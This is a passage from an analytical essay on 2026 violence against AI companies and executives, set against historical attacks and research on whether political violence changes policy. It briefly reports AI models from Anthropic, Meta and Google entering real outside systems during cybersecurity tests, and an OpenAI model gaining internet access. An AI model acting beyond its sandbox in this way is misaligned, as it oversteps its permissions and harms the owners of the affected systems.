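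The attack on Altman's home four days later damaged a gate and hurt nobody. Prosecutors say that Moreno-Gama then went to OpenAI's headquarters and threatened to burn it down and kill the people inside. Associated Press' *Man accused in Molotov cocktail attack of OpenAI CEO's home* (2026) reports that he was carrying a document that discussed the danger of AI and "our impending extinction". California charged him with attempting to murder Altman and a security guard and with attempted arson, charges that carry between 19 years and life in prison. Courthouse News' *Man accused of throwing Molotov cocktail at OpenAI CEO’s home* reports that federal prosecutors first charged him with firearms and explosives offences and later added to the charges.

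He pleaded not guilty in the state case on 5 May (Newsday, 2026). His public defender, Diamond Ward, had already called the case "a property crime at best" (Bloomberg Government, *Sam Altman Attacker Had Mental Health Crisis, Defense Says*, 2026). In June police were trying to find out whether a young woman had helped him (Maxwell, *Police Search For Potential Co-Conspirator In OpenAI Firebomb Attack*, 2026).

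On 8 July the court heard that Moreno-Gama had a diagnosis that could make him eligible for treatment instead of a trial. Ward said the defence was not seeking this for now, and that he had been suffering from acute psychosis at the time of the attack. The judge set a preliminary hearing for 19 August to determine whether there is enough evidence for a trial, according to ABC7 San Francisco's *Man accused of throwing Molotov cocktail at OpenAI CEO's SF home* (2026). If Moreno-Gama did carry out the attack, illness and a sincere fear of AI could both have contributed to it.

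The third incident may have had nothing to do with AI. Early on 12 April police responded to reports of gunfire in Altman's neighbourhood, and later arrested two people whose car had passed a house there. The Next Web's *Two arrested after gunfire near Sam Altman’s home, days after Molotov attack* (2026) called this the second security incident at Altman's property in three days. But the police announcement of the arrests (SFPD, 2026) mentions neither Altman nor a motive. Officers booked both people for negligent discharge of a gun, an offence that does not require intent to hurt anyone. Without more evidence, the shooting should not count as an attack on an AI company.

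Threats against AI companies were also rising by July, according to *The AI Backlash Has Tech Executives Fearing for Their Lives* (Hindustan Times, 2026), a republished Wall Street Journal story. The Global Network on Extremism and Technology (GNET, 2026) reports that researchers as well as executives have received threats.

A man told Claude, Anthropic's AI model, that he had bought a rifle and had the company's chief executive, Dario Amodei, "in his sights". Anthropic reported him to the San Francisco police. He later told a local newspaper that he had been joking. Daniel Boguslaw reported in The American Prospect in September 2026 that Anthropic had refused to show the police the man's messages, citing its own policy.

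### How researchers assess the threat

Lubrano describes the attacks as fragmented but converging, because lone individuals and small cells, mostly acting separately, have chosen similar targets. He expects low-level sabotage to continue and thinks the attack on Altman could inspire others.

In his view, anti-technology attackers follow two strategies. Some attack prominent people to set an example, as the anarchists of the 1880s did with propaganda of the deed. Others attack power supplies and data centres, hoping to hasten the collapse of technological society. He argues that both strategies tend to escalate.

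The evidence for escalation is fairly thin. Lubrano himself says that nobody has a comprehensive database of anti-technology attacks, because existing ones classify them as left-wing, anarchist, environmentalist or right-wing violence. Without one, it is hard to tell a lasting rise from a cluster of incidents in one unusual week. One of his examples, a Latin American network that killed a nanotechnology scientist in Mexico in 2011 and went on to claim 48 attacks in all, seems to have become much less active in recent years. He also considers attacks on individuals by anti-technology extremists far less severe than jihadist or right-wing terrorism.

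According to the Counter Extremism Project's *Anti-Tech Extremism and the Data Center Challenge*, an April 2026 article in CTC Sentinel, the journal of West Point's Combating Terrorism Center, argues that AI is already changing the economic, institutional and social conditions from which political violence can emerge. Lubrano gives more weight to older movements and ideas, especially those of Theodore Kaczynski, the "Unabomber", who killed three people in a campaign against technology between 1978 and 1996. The difference is partly one of emphasis, because Lubrano accepts that people with no ties to any movement also carry out attacks. If the danger comes mainly from existing movements, it should rise and fall with them, but if AI itself creates the grievances, the danger could grow as more people lose work to AI, and the police would have no particular group to watch.

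Lubrano also cites a study that suggests why anger at AI might turn into attacks on people. When an algorithm causes harm, it is often hard to say who was responsible. The study argues that this "accountability gap" directs anger towards visible individuals and buildings.

The Soufan Center (2026), an American security research group, reports a prediction by the scholar Yannick Veilleux-Lepage that attackers will turn to unprotected local officials as executives improve their security. In its monitoring, the group found some of the most threatening language in disputes over new data centres. The shooting at Gibson's home fits the prediction about targets but not the explanation, because it happened four days before the attack on Altman. Someone angry about a particular data centre may blame the councillor who supported it.

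Surveys have begun to measure how many people might sympathise with such attacks. GNET's *Anti-Technology Narratives That May Lead to Violence Spread Online* (2026) cites a study that found a robust association between fear of technology and support for political violence among American adults. This does not show that the fear causes the support, because people who feel threatened in general may report both. It also does not show that people who support violence in a survey would commit it.

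In October the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS) in Washington published a study of the same risk. *Will AI Concerns Become a New Source of Terrorism?* (McCabe, 2026) compares the record of anti-AI violence with how earlier terrorist causes emerged.

### Prosecutors and company security

American officials quickly called the attack on Altman's home terrorism. Craig Missakian, the federal prosecutor for San Francisco, promised to treat it as "an act of domestic terrorism". Prosecutors brought the charges under existing laws on murder, arson, firearms and explosives, so they did not need a new one.

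The attorney general, Pam Bondi, had said much the same in March 2025 about attacks on property belonging to the carmaker Tesla. An anarchist campaign against Tesla that spring overlapped with a far larger lawful protest against its chief executive, Elon Musk, over his role in the government. Lubrano thinks the overlap made the two harder to tell apart.

He also criticizes a recent American counter-terrorism strategy that makes far-left terrorism a top priority. Anarchists have carried out many attacks on technology, but so have eco-fascists and people with no clear ideology. A strategy aimed at the left could therefore miss some attackers and cast suspicion on peaceful left-wing critics of technology. The attacks on AI companies probably had little influence on the strategy, which reflects the administration's wider dispute with the left.

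AI companies have hired national security and counter-terrorism experts, according to AlterNet's *Americans are fighting rapid technological change — with violence* (2026). Anthropic, the best-documented case, told The Wall Street Journal in July that it tracks worrying behaviour over time through a "person-of-interest process". The newspaper reported that Anthropic's security staff had already been tracking several of the people involved in incidents the company reported to the police.

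Some of this monitoring began well before April 2026. Boguslaw found a 2025 podcast in which two of Anthropic's security managers described using an outside company to track risks. The year before, the company had warned them that a protest would start earlier than planned, and they moved an executive out of its way. One of the managers said the aim was to make the work predictive and preventative. The attack on Altman probably led Anthropic to expand a system it was already building.

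Boguslaw calls this a "pre-crime" approach and sees it as surveillance of dissent. His strongest evidence is an August 2026 job advertisement for an intelligence specialist, which listed "activism" with terrorism and crime among the threats to investigate. The company did not respond to his questions. Steering an executive around a demonstration is ordinary security work, and a company has good reason to report somebody who says he is targeting its chief executive. But activism is lawful, and the advertisement groups it with terrorism. If the specialist's files reached the police, people who had only protested could come under investigation.

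Boguslaw also worries about a proposal by the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation that the government classify AI as critical infrastructure, like water and electricity. He describes the group as an AI booster, although it has often campaigned for tighter rules on AI companies. The classification would not in itself make any protest illegal, but it could, as he says, give the companies more access to federal intelligence and more influence over what officials regard as a threat. Britain went further when it extended its infrastructure law to animal laboratories, because it created an offence that covers peaceful obstruction.

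The largest companies have not visibly withdrawn from AI out of fear. OpenAI paused the training and evaluation of its most capable models for eleven days in September 2026, but it did so because a research model had gained limited access to the internet. Individual researchers may have left the field or turned down prominent jobs because of the threats, and would have had little reason to announce it.

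### What campaigners and companies said

Groups that campaign for stricter control of AI immediately condemned the attack on Altman. Anthony Aguirre, the head of the Future of Life Institute, said that violence and intimidation had "no place in the conversation about the future of AI". About two years before the attack, Moreno-Gama had joined the online forum of PauseAI, which wants to halt the development of the most powerful AI systems. PauseAI said that he had no role in the group and had posted about 34 messages. None explicitly called for violence, though the group had flagged one as "ambiguous". Discord, which hosts the forum, banned him. The Associated Press report contains no accusation by prosecutors that either group was involved in the attack.

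Altman came closer to linking the attack with public criticism, but he did not blame any particular group. In a blog post that day, he wrote that "fear and anxiety about AI is justified" and asked people to "de-escalate the rhetoric and tactics". A few days earlier, The New Yorker had published a long, critical investigation of him and OpenAI, and his request could be read as an appeal to campaigners, journalists or both. After Haymarket, by contrast, the authorities used the bombing as grounds to raid and prosecute people who had not thrown the bomb.

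Others think the industry's own language contributes to the danger. Combs (2026), in *'AI evangelism' is contributing to anti-tech extremism, experts say*, reports the argument that people can become desperate when they hear that AI is both inevitable and disruptive. In August, Amodei rejected the related criticism that warnings about risk from him and other AI leaders were the main cause of the public's negative view of AI. He accepted that the public had a negative view, but blamed a "crisis of trust" in companies, governments and the technology industry.

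These explanations are compatible, and neither makes peaceful critics responsible for a firebombing. Many people have heard the warnings and the promises, and very few have attacked anyone. Lubrano advises companies and governments to protect likely targets but also to talk to lawful critics, because treating those critics as extremists would seem to confirm what actual extremists say about surveillance and oppression. In a later interview with AlterNet, he was not optimistic that officials would avoid the mistakes they had made with other forms of extremism.

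### The White House accord and Amodei's proposals

AI regulation was advancing in several states before the attacks of April 2026. California passed a safety law for developers of the most advanced models in September 2025, and New York passed one in December. President Trump opposed most state regulation of AI and was trying to limit it, but later in 2026 his administration and the AI companies agreed on closer oversight. By then, the attacks were only one of several pressures on both.

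| 2026 | Attacks and threats | AI incidents and appeals | Policy |
|---|---|---|---|
| April | Shooting in Indianapolis; firebomb at Altman's home | Anthropic restricts a model because of its hacking ability | — |
| July | Reports of rising threats to AI companies | More than 1,100 AI company employees appeal to the government | — |
| August | Report of the threat to Amodei | Anthropic and Meta acknowledge that models entered outside systems | — |
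| September | — | Google reports similar incidents; Amodei calls for a slowdown | White House accord |
| November | — | — | Amodei proposes legislation |
| December | — | — | Six companies accept deadlines under the accord |

In April, Anthropic released Claude Mythos Preview, at first only to selected organisations so that they could repair their systems, because the model was much better than its predecessors at exploiting software flaws. Its abilities gave governments a practical reason to worry about AI in the same month as the attack on Altman, which makes it difficult to attribute any general rise in official concern to the attack.

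The companies' own models then began to cause security incidents. Between 30 July and 9 September, Anthropic disclosed four cases in which Claude models had broken into real outside systems during cybersecurity tests. According to *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (Anthropic, 2026), the models' instructions described a simulation, but a set-up mistake had connected them to the internet. Meta and Google confirmed that their models had also entered real companies' systems during tests.

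On 29 September President Trump and leading AI companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a set of voluntary commitments. Reuters reported on 3 December that six companies, including OpenAI and Anthropic, had agreed to form internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by the end of the year. Minimum standards for their internal controls are due by the end of January 2027.

These measures closely fit the summer's incidents. A safety team or an auditor might notice that a test is connected to the internet, but neither would make an executive's home safer. The accord also came less than three weeks after Anthropic's last disclosure in the series, but more than five months after the attack on Altman.

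The fit is less decisive on whether the attack drew attention to the alleged attacker's grievance. The document that police found on Moreno-Gama discussed human extinction, and better oversight of AI would also partly address that fear. But scientists, campaigners and the companies' own leaders had been warning of the same danger for years. Altman asked Congress in 2023 to license the most powerful models.

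The employees who appealed to the government in July were also much better placed than an attacker to influence policy, because they worked for the companies concerned and had made a specific request. In their open letter, *Pacing the Frontier*, they asked the government to support an international effort to develop tools for deliberately pacing automated AI development.

Amodei's proposals closely resemble theirs, and the title of his November essay, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, echoes that of their letter. He wants mandatory risk assessments, outside testing, evaluators inside the companies and government power to block dangerous training. He also suggests waiting perhaps 60 to 90 days before using a much stronger model to help build the next one. David Sacks, an adviser to Trump, dismissed the plan as "regulatory capture", meaning that established companies would shape the rules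 to suit themselves.

Fear for their own safety could have made Altman and Amodei more willing to support a slowdown, but it could equally have made them ask for police protection and harsher sentences. Two federal officials said openly that Thompson's killing had influenced the health insurers' pledge of 2025. Similar statements from the people who negotiated the accord would be good evidence that the attacks mattered, but the summer's disclosures and appeals are enough to explain the accord without the attacks.

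### Limits on data centres

Organised opposition to data centres was also well established before the attacks at Meudon and Indianapolis. Residents from both main American parties object to the noise, the land and water use, and the effect on electricity bills. Data Center Watch, a research project that follows these disputes, counted $64 billion of American projects that local opposition had helped to block or delay between May 2024 and March 2025. In August 2025 the city of St. Charles, Missouri, stopped accepting new data centre applications for a year. In February 2026 New York legislators proposed a halt of at least three years, and several other states were considering similar bills.

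The attacks therefore cannot have started the movement to limit data centres, and there is little reason to think that they strengthened it. The Soufan Center points out that local councils had to decide most cases because the federal government had provided little guidance. An attack in one city gives a council elsewhere no new information about its own water supply or electricity prices. Violence could even weaken the opposition if a project's supporters use it to discredit residents who have only spoken at meetings.

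Intimidation is harder to rule out, because a councillor who hears about the shooting at Gibson's home may vote against a data centre, or decide not to stand again, without saying that fear was the reason. But lawful opposition had already succeeded in Indianapolis more than six months before the shooting. In September 2025, Google withdrew its plan for a large data centre in the south-east of the city just before the council was due to vote on it. Residents had campaigned against the plan for months and persuaded many councillors to oppose it.

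## How the cases compare, and what wider studies of political violence find

The table compares fourteen cases. A dash means there was no notable change of that kind. The last column is a judgement, and it often differs for two changes in the same row, because an attack can lead to a new police force but have nothing to do with a safety law from the same period.

| Target | Prior trend | Protective law | Industry regulation | Voluntary undertaking | Main channel | Confidence that the attack caused the change |
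|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pennsylvania mine officials, 1860s–1870s | Towards mine safety rules | Special police and court, 1867 | Mine safety act, 1870 | — | Backlash | High for the police and court; very low for the safety act |
| Chicago police at Haymarket, 1886 | Towards a shorter working day | Illinois conspiracy law, 1887 | — | — | Backlash | High |
| Henry Clay Frick, 1892 | Against hired guards | — | Anti-Pinkerton Act and state laws | — | Weak backlash | Very low |
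| French parliament and president, 1893–94 | Incitement already a crime | Three laws against anarchists | — | — | Backlash | Very high |
| President McKinley, 1901 | Little antitrust enforcement | New York and federal laws against anarchists | Antitrust suits from 1902 | — | Succession; backlash | High for both |
| Los Angeles Times, 1910 | Growing demand for a labour inquiry | — | Federal inquiry, but no rules | — | Agenda-setting; backlash | Moderate |
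| Wall Street, 1920 | State securities laws spreading | — | New York's Martin Act, 1921 | — | None | Very low |
| Dan Takuma of Mitsui, 1932 | Growing hostility to big business | — | Wartime controls from 1937 | Charity, share sales, family's withdrawal | Intimidation; succession | Moderate for the charity and withdrawal; low for the rest |
| Italian labour advisers, 1985–2002 | Towards more flexible pay and employment | — | Reforms mostly continued | — | None clear | Low |
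| Abortion providers, from 1976 | State restrictions growing | Clinic entrances act, 1994 | State restrictions and bans | — | Backlash; intimidation | Moderate for the 1994 act; very low for the restrictions |
| Huntingdon Life Sciences, 1999–2014 | Stricter welfare rules, tougher penalties | British act, 2005; American act, 2006 | European directive, 2010; plans of 2025 | — | Intimidation; backlash | High for the protective laws; low for the regulation |
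| Shinzo Abe, 2022 | Little official action against the church | — | Donations law; church dissolved | — | Agenda-setting | Very high for the law; high for the dissolution |
| Brian Thompson, 2024 | Towards limits on prior authorization | — | State laws, 2025 | Anthem's retreat; insurers' pledge | Agenda-setting | High for Anthem; moderate for the pledge; low for the laws |
| AI companies, 2025–26 | State AI laws, limits on data centres | — | — | White House accord | None visible | Very low |

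### When protective laws came

Protective laws followed in six of the fourteen cases, and the attacks probably helped to cause all six. Governments moved fastest when attackers struck the state. The French parliament tightened its press law within three days of the bomb in its chamber, and New York passed its law against anarchists seven months after McKinley's death. Private businesses waited longer for protection. SHAC had been campaigning against Huntingdon for about six years when Britain passed the 2005 Act, and arsonists had been attacking abortion clinics for eighteen years before Congress passed a law to protect the clinics.

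Businesses seem to have obtained such laws mainly when a campaign used methods that existing law handled badly, such as threatening a laboratory's suppliers or sitting in a clinic doorway. A shooting by one person leaves less for a new law to address, which fits the lack of any new law after the attacks on Frick and Thompson. Haymarket and the McKinley assassination are exceptions, because officials blamed a whole movement for what one person had done. The Los Angeles bombing is the opposite exception, since the ironworkers' leaders had run a bombing campaign for years but prosecutors could convict them under existing laws.

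### When attacks led to regulation

The two attacks that most plausibly changed an industry's or organisation's binding obligations both killed politicians. The US government sued the trusts after McKinley's death, and the Japanese government moved against the Unification Church after Abe's. Public sympathy for the victims did not protect the trusts or the church, because they were not the ones attacked.

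Attacks on a company's own people or premises had weaker results. They helped to bring about a federal inquiry, Mitsui's reforms and the insurers' pledge, but no such attack in these cases clearly produced a binding rule on the company's industry. Sympathy for the victims or lobbying by the industry could explain this, but there are too few cases to separate the two explanations.

Agenda-setting was the main channel, or one of two, in three cases: the Los Angeles bombing, Abe's assassination and Thompson's killing. All three involved organised, lawful advocates, a definite proposal, and a grievance that many people came to share. Only the advocates were clearly in place before the attack in all three cases. The reformers of 1911 wrote their petition after the McNamaras had pleaded guilty, and much of the Japanese public became angry with the church only after Abe's death. Having a reform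 already drafted therefore helps but may not be essential.

These conditions do not guarantee that an attack will set the agenda. Opponents of animal experiments had public sympathy, established organisations and detailed proposals, but there is little sign that the violence advanced their reforms. Japan's ruling party also had its own reasons to act against the church.

The conditions also make an attack's effect harder to detect, since a popular reform with good advocates and a finished draft may be about to pass without the attack. The Abe case is convincing largely because the lawyers had been ready for years and the government had done little before the assassination.

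In American gun policy, a recent tragedy and broad public support often fail to change how state legislators vote. One possible reason, according to *Are Politicians Responsive to Mass Shootings?* (2025), is that legislators who break with their party risk a primary challenge and trouble from interest groups. Even a shooting in a legislator's own district may not outweigh those risks.

### How often terrorist groups get what they want

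Abrahms (2006) made the best-known count of how often political violence succeeds. He compared stated aims with outcomes for the 28 groups that the US State Department had listed as foreign terrorist organisations since 2001. The groups had 42 policy objectives and achieved three, or 7 per cent. Hezbollah achieved two by driving international peacekeepers and later Israeli troops out of southern Lebanon. The Tamil Tigers achieved the third by winning control of part of Sri Lanka.

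Abrahms counted generously in one respect, crediting violence with every success even if something else, such as a peace process, had contributed. Including the four "limited successes" he left out of the total would raise the rate to 17 per cent.

The choice of target mattered most. Groups that mainly attacked soldiers, police and diplomats achieved three of their 14 objectives, while those that mainly attacked civilians, a category in which Abrahms includes businesses, achieved none of their 28. He thinks people judge attackers' aims by the harm they do, so a government whose citizens are dying concludes that the group wants to destroy its society. It then sees no point in concessions, even if the group's actual demand is modest.

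Rose and Murphy (2007), in *Does Terrorism Ever Work?*, agreed that such groups rarely succeed but offered a counterexample. In March 2004 jihadists bombed commuter trains in Madrid, killing 191 people, partly to make Spain withdraw its troops from Iraq. Three days later voters unexpectedly removed the governing party, and the new government brought the troops home. Rose and Murphy also noted that the bombers belonged to a loose network that would not appear on an official list, and that they had influenced voters rather than the sitting government.

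Abrahms replied that the last polls had shown the parties almost level, and that voters mainly punished the government for blaming Basque separatists after evidence had begun to point to others. His reply weakens the example but does not refute it, because the government could not have misled voters about the bombing if it had not happened. Rose and Murphy themselves thought the combination of circumstances was rare and possibly unique.

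The State Department's list would also omit groups that won and disbanded before 2001, which makes violence look less successful than it was. Omitting groups that collapsed after a few attacks has the opposite effect.

Evidence from Israel suggests that the amount of violence matters too. *Does terrorism work?* compares places that suffered more and fewer attacks between 1988 and 2006. Local attacks made Israelis more willing to give up territory to the Palestinians, but beyond a certain level of violence they became less willing. Voters also moved towards right-wing parties while those parties moved to the left, so election results alone would have been misleading.

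Abrahms's finding applies only partly to attacks on business figures. It is a good reason to doubt that violence will force a government to accept an attacker's whole programme, and the anarchists' record is consistent with it. But he studied lasting organisations with stated demands, while Berkman and Mangione each carried out a single attack. He also deliberately excluded publicity and recognition, which he accepts terrorism often wins. His 7 per cent figure is therefore of little use in judging agenda-setting, the most important form of influence after the deaths of Abe and Thompson.

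### Killing leaders

Countries where people try to kill the leader are often unstable already, so comparing them with more stable countries would exaggerate the effect of an assassination. *Hit or Miss?* (Jones and Olken, 2009) instead compares successful attempts with failed ones. Whether a bullet hits or narrowly misses is largely a matter of luck, so the two groups of countries should otherwise be similar.

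"Hit or Miss? The Effect of Assassinations on Institutions and War", by Benjamin Jones and Benjamin Olken, covers 298 attempts on national leaders between 1875 and 2004, 59 of them fatal. A country was about 13 percentage points more likely to move towards democracy after the killing of an autocrat than after a failed attempt on one. Assassinations also affected the intensity of small conflicts.

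The comparison measures the difference between successful and failed assassination attempts, and failed attempts can have effects of their own. If surviving autocrats respond with repression, part of the 13 points comes from the harm done by failed attempts. The result therefore does not show that trying to kill an autocrat makes democracy more likely.

The obvious explanation for the result is the change of leader, as it was in the study of share prices after McKinley was shot. An autocrat can block change in a whole political system, and his death removes that obstacle. A company head has no such power, so the finding should not apply to attacks on executives.

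*The impact of political assassinations on turnout* (Arjona, Chacon and Garcia-Montoya, 2025) makes the same comparison for less powerful victims, using nearly 2,000 killings of local politicians in Colombia since 1980. Fewer people voted in municipalities where the killers succeeded than where they failed. Candidates and voters were probably both afraid, though the violence took place during a long civil war.

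This is closer to the shooting at an Indianapolis councillor's home than to the murder of a president, because local officials are numerous and often unprotected. The Brennan Center's *Political Violence Is Distorting American Lawmaking* (2025) warns that threats can affect officials' votes and policy choices.

### Protests and riots

*Agenda Seeding* (Wasow, 2020) studied Black-led protests in the United States between 1960 and 1972. It counted a county as exposed if a protest of at least ten people had taken place within 100 miles in the two years before a presidential election. In counties that were 90 per cent white, nearby nonviolent protest raised the vote share of the Democrats, then the party more closely associated with civil rights, by about 1.6 percentage points, while violent protest lowered it by 2.2 to 5.4 points.

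Riots might have broken out in places where white voters were already turning against the Democrats. To separate the effect of the riots from that trend, Wasow used rainfall in the week after the assassination of Martin Luther King on 4 April 1968. There were 137 violent protests that month, but rain keeps people indoors, so some counties escaped unrest for a reason unrelated to their politics. Wasow predicted from rainfall where unrest would occur, then compared the predictions with the vote in November. He estimated that violent protest reduced the Democratic vote by 5.6 to 7.9 points in mostly white counties.

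He then simulated the 1968 election 10,000 times without the April violence, and the Democrat, Hubert Humphrey, beat Richard Nixon in about 75 per cent of the simulations. He assumed that the effect was smaller, about two points, and that every vote the Democrats had lost went to Nixon.

The rainfall method works only if that week's rain did not affect the vote in any other way. Mellon (2025), in *Rain, Rain, Go Away*, reviewed 289 studies that used weather this way and identified 194 possible violations of that assumption. He showed that other effects of weather could plausibly be large enough to overturn many published results. Wasow partly addresses this problem by showing that rain before the assassination, or later in April when there was little unrest, had no clear relationship with the vote. But his rainfall estimates are at least three times as large as those from his simpler comparisons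 for the same month, which show a loss of 1.6 to 1.8 points, so his evidence is more convincing on the direction of the effect than on its size.

Wasow also cites a result that points the other way. Enos, Kaufman and Sands (2019) studied the Los Angeles riot of 1992, which began after a jury acquitted police officers who had beaten a Black motorist, Rodney King. Five weeks later Californians voted on borrowing money for public schools and universities, as they had done in 1990. Black residents and the rioters' sympathisers had long complained about the schools, while the universities had little to do with the riot. The effect can therefore be estimated as:

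effect = change in support for schools − change in support for universities

Across 1,676 precincts in the Los Angeles basin, the effect was 4.9 percentage points. It was larger among Black voters (7.3 points) than white voters (2.8), and larger near the centre of the riot. In California as a whole, it was slightly negative. The riot seems to have worked mainly by bringing new voters to the polls, since Black residents' survey answers about education spending hardly changed.

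The main weakness is that there was only one earlier pair of votes to compare. Support for schools and support for universities might already have been diverging in those neighbourhoods. The estimate also cannot separate the effect of the riot from that of local anger at the acquittals.

The two findings may both be right, because Wasow measured how white voters across the country chose a president, while the Los Angeles study measured how people living near a riot voted on local needs. According to Blei, Enos himself has warned against drawing lessons for today from the 1960s, when racial tension was near its peak and riots were far more destructive.

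Neither estimate should be applied directly to an attack on an executive, because a riot involves thousands of people, whose neighbours may share their grievance and can vote nearby. Wasow's account of the news media is more useful. Protesters' violence shifted coverage and political debate from civil rights to public order, much as the attacks on clinics gave their opponents a reason to talk about safety. Congress addressed both civil rights and public order in April 1968, when it added a measure against rioting to that year's Civil Rights Act. The role of party is also less clear for newer grievances. The Carnegie Endowment's *Political Violence in the US* lists fear of AI among motives for violence that do not clearly belong to the left or the right.

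### The radical flank effect

Violence can also affect policy by changing support for a movement's moderates. The effect of a movement's extreme wing on that support is called the *radical flank effect*. It may help the moderates by making them look more reasonable by comparison, or hurt them if people hold them responsible for what the extremists do.

Simpson, Willer and Feinberg (2022), in *Radical flanks of social movements can increase support for moderate factions*, tested how a radical group affects support for a moderate one in two online experiments with 2,772 people. Participants first read about one group in the animal rights or climate movement. Some read that its members marched peacefully. Others read that they blocked traffic and threw blood on delivery trucks or, in the climate version, damaged fossil fuel companies' property and threw stones at employees' cars. Everyone then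 read the same description of a second, moderate group.

The radical tactics slightly raised average support for the moderate group, from 5.01 to 5.25 in the animal rights experiment and from 69.3 to 73.2, on a different scale, in the climate experiment. Each gain was about a seventh of a standard deviation, a measure of how widely people's answers vary. In the animal rights experiment, support for the radical group fell about four times as far as support for the moderate group rose. Whether the group using radical tactics had radical or moderate aims made no detectable difference to support for the moderate group.

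Simpson and colleagues admit that their design favoured a positive result. Participants read about the two groups in quick succession, which encouraged them to compare the two. In real life, opponents also try to make a movement's factions look like one group, as Chicago's authorities did after Haymarket. Although the moderate group gained supporters, the radical tactics did not change participants' views on wider animal rights questions, such as whether they would eat less meat.

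Other experiments have had mixed results. *Extreme Protest Tactics Reduce Popular Support for Social Movements* reports three in which such tactics reduced support for the cause. Dasch, Bellm and colleagues, in *The Radical Flank*, ran one experiment in Britain with 485 people and another in the United States with 455. In the British experiment, a radical flank increased support for the moderates, while the clearest effect in the American one was a loss of support for the radicals. In November 2022, climate protesters blocked London's orbital motorway without violence. In surveys before and after the blockade, greater awareness of the protesters was associated with more support for Friends of the Earth, a moderate group.

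The strength of a movement's extreme wing may explain some of the disagreement. According to the conference paper *Strength in Weakness*, a weak extreme wing makes the moderates look reasonable, while a strong one damages the movement's credibility and provokes a backlash.

None of these experiments involved a murder. They are most relevant to vandalism and disruption, such as parts of the campaign against Huntingdon, and offer little evidence about how people would judge a peaceful campaign after someone on its side had killed an executive.

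Recent studies of real attacks deal mostly with attitudes to violence. Dolan (2026), in *The folk hero narrative surrounding Luigi Mangione increased Democrats' support for violence*, describes a study by Chiara Vargiu and Alessandro Nai, who found that Democrats became more supportive of partisan violence after Mangione's arrest. PsyPost's *Trump assassination attempt lowered Republican support for violence and boosted party unity* reports that Republicans became less supportive of violence after the attack on their own candidate. People's reactions may depend on whether they sympathise with the attacker or the victim. Neither result shows that opinion on health insurance or any other policy changed.

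Researchers running experiments on the subject also have trouble finding people whom earlier attacks have not already influenced. The Loop's *What political violence does to citizens* points out that almost everyone has read about political violence, so an invented story about another attack may have little effect on their answers.

### Forgotten attacks

Famous attacks are an unrepresentative sample, so any list drawn from histories and news reports, including the table of fourteen cases, will tend to make violence look more effective than it is.

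Suppose that ten of 200 attacks on businesses change policy, and that people remember eight of those ten but only 19 of the other 190.

| | Attacks | Attacks that changed policy | Rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Remembered | 27 | 8 | 30% |
| Forgotten | 173 | 2 | 1% |
| All | 200 | 10 | 5% |

Studying only the remembered attacks can overstate how often attacks changed policy. In a hypothetical example, three in ten remembered attacks changed policy, but the rate falls to one in twenty when forgotten attacks are included. The ironworkers' union bombed about 70 sites, yet most histories mention only the explosion at the Los Angeles Times. Hardly anyone remembers Charles Gallo's attack on the Paris Stock Exchange.

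Even with better records, researchers would have to decide what to count. They could treat the ironworkers' bombings as 70 separate attacks or as one campaign, and they could include or exclude attacks that failed to hurt anyone and plots that the police stopped.

The success rate depends just as much on how success is defined. If only a binding rule on an industry or organisation counts, two of the fourteen cases qualify (McKinley and Abe), or 14 per cent. Including the labour inquiry, Mitsui's reforms and the insurers' pledge raises the total to five, or 36 per cent. A reader could reasonably exclude Mitsui, because much of its reform had earlier origins.

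Effects can also be forgotten because nobody recorded them. Economists could measure what the attacks on clinics did by using official counts of abortions and births, but there are seldom such records of people who quit a job out of fear. Histories of this kind probably exaggerate how often attacks change the law and understate how often they frighten people into leaving their work.
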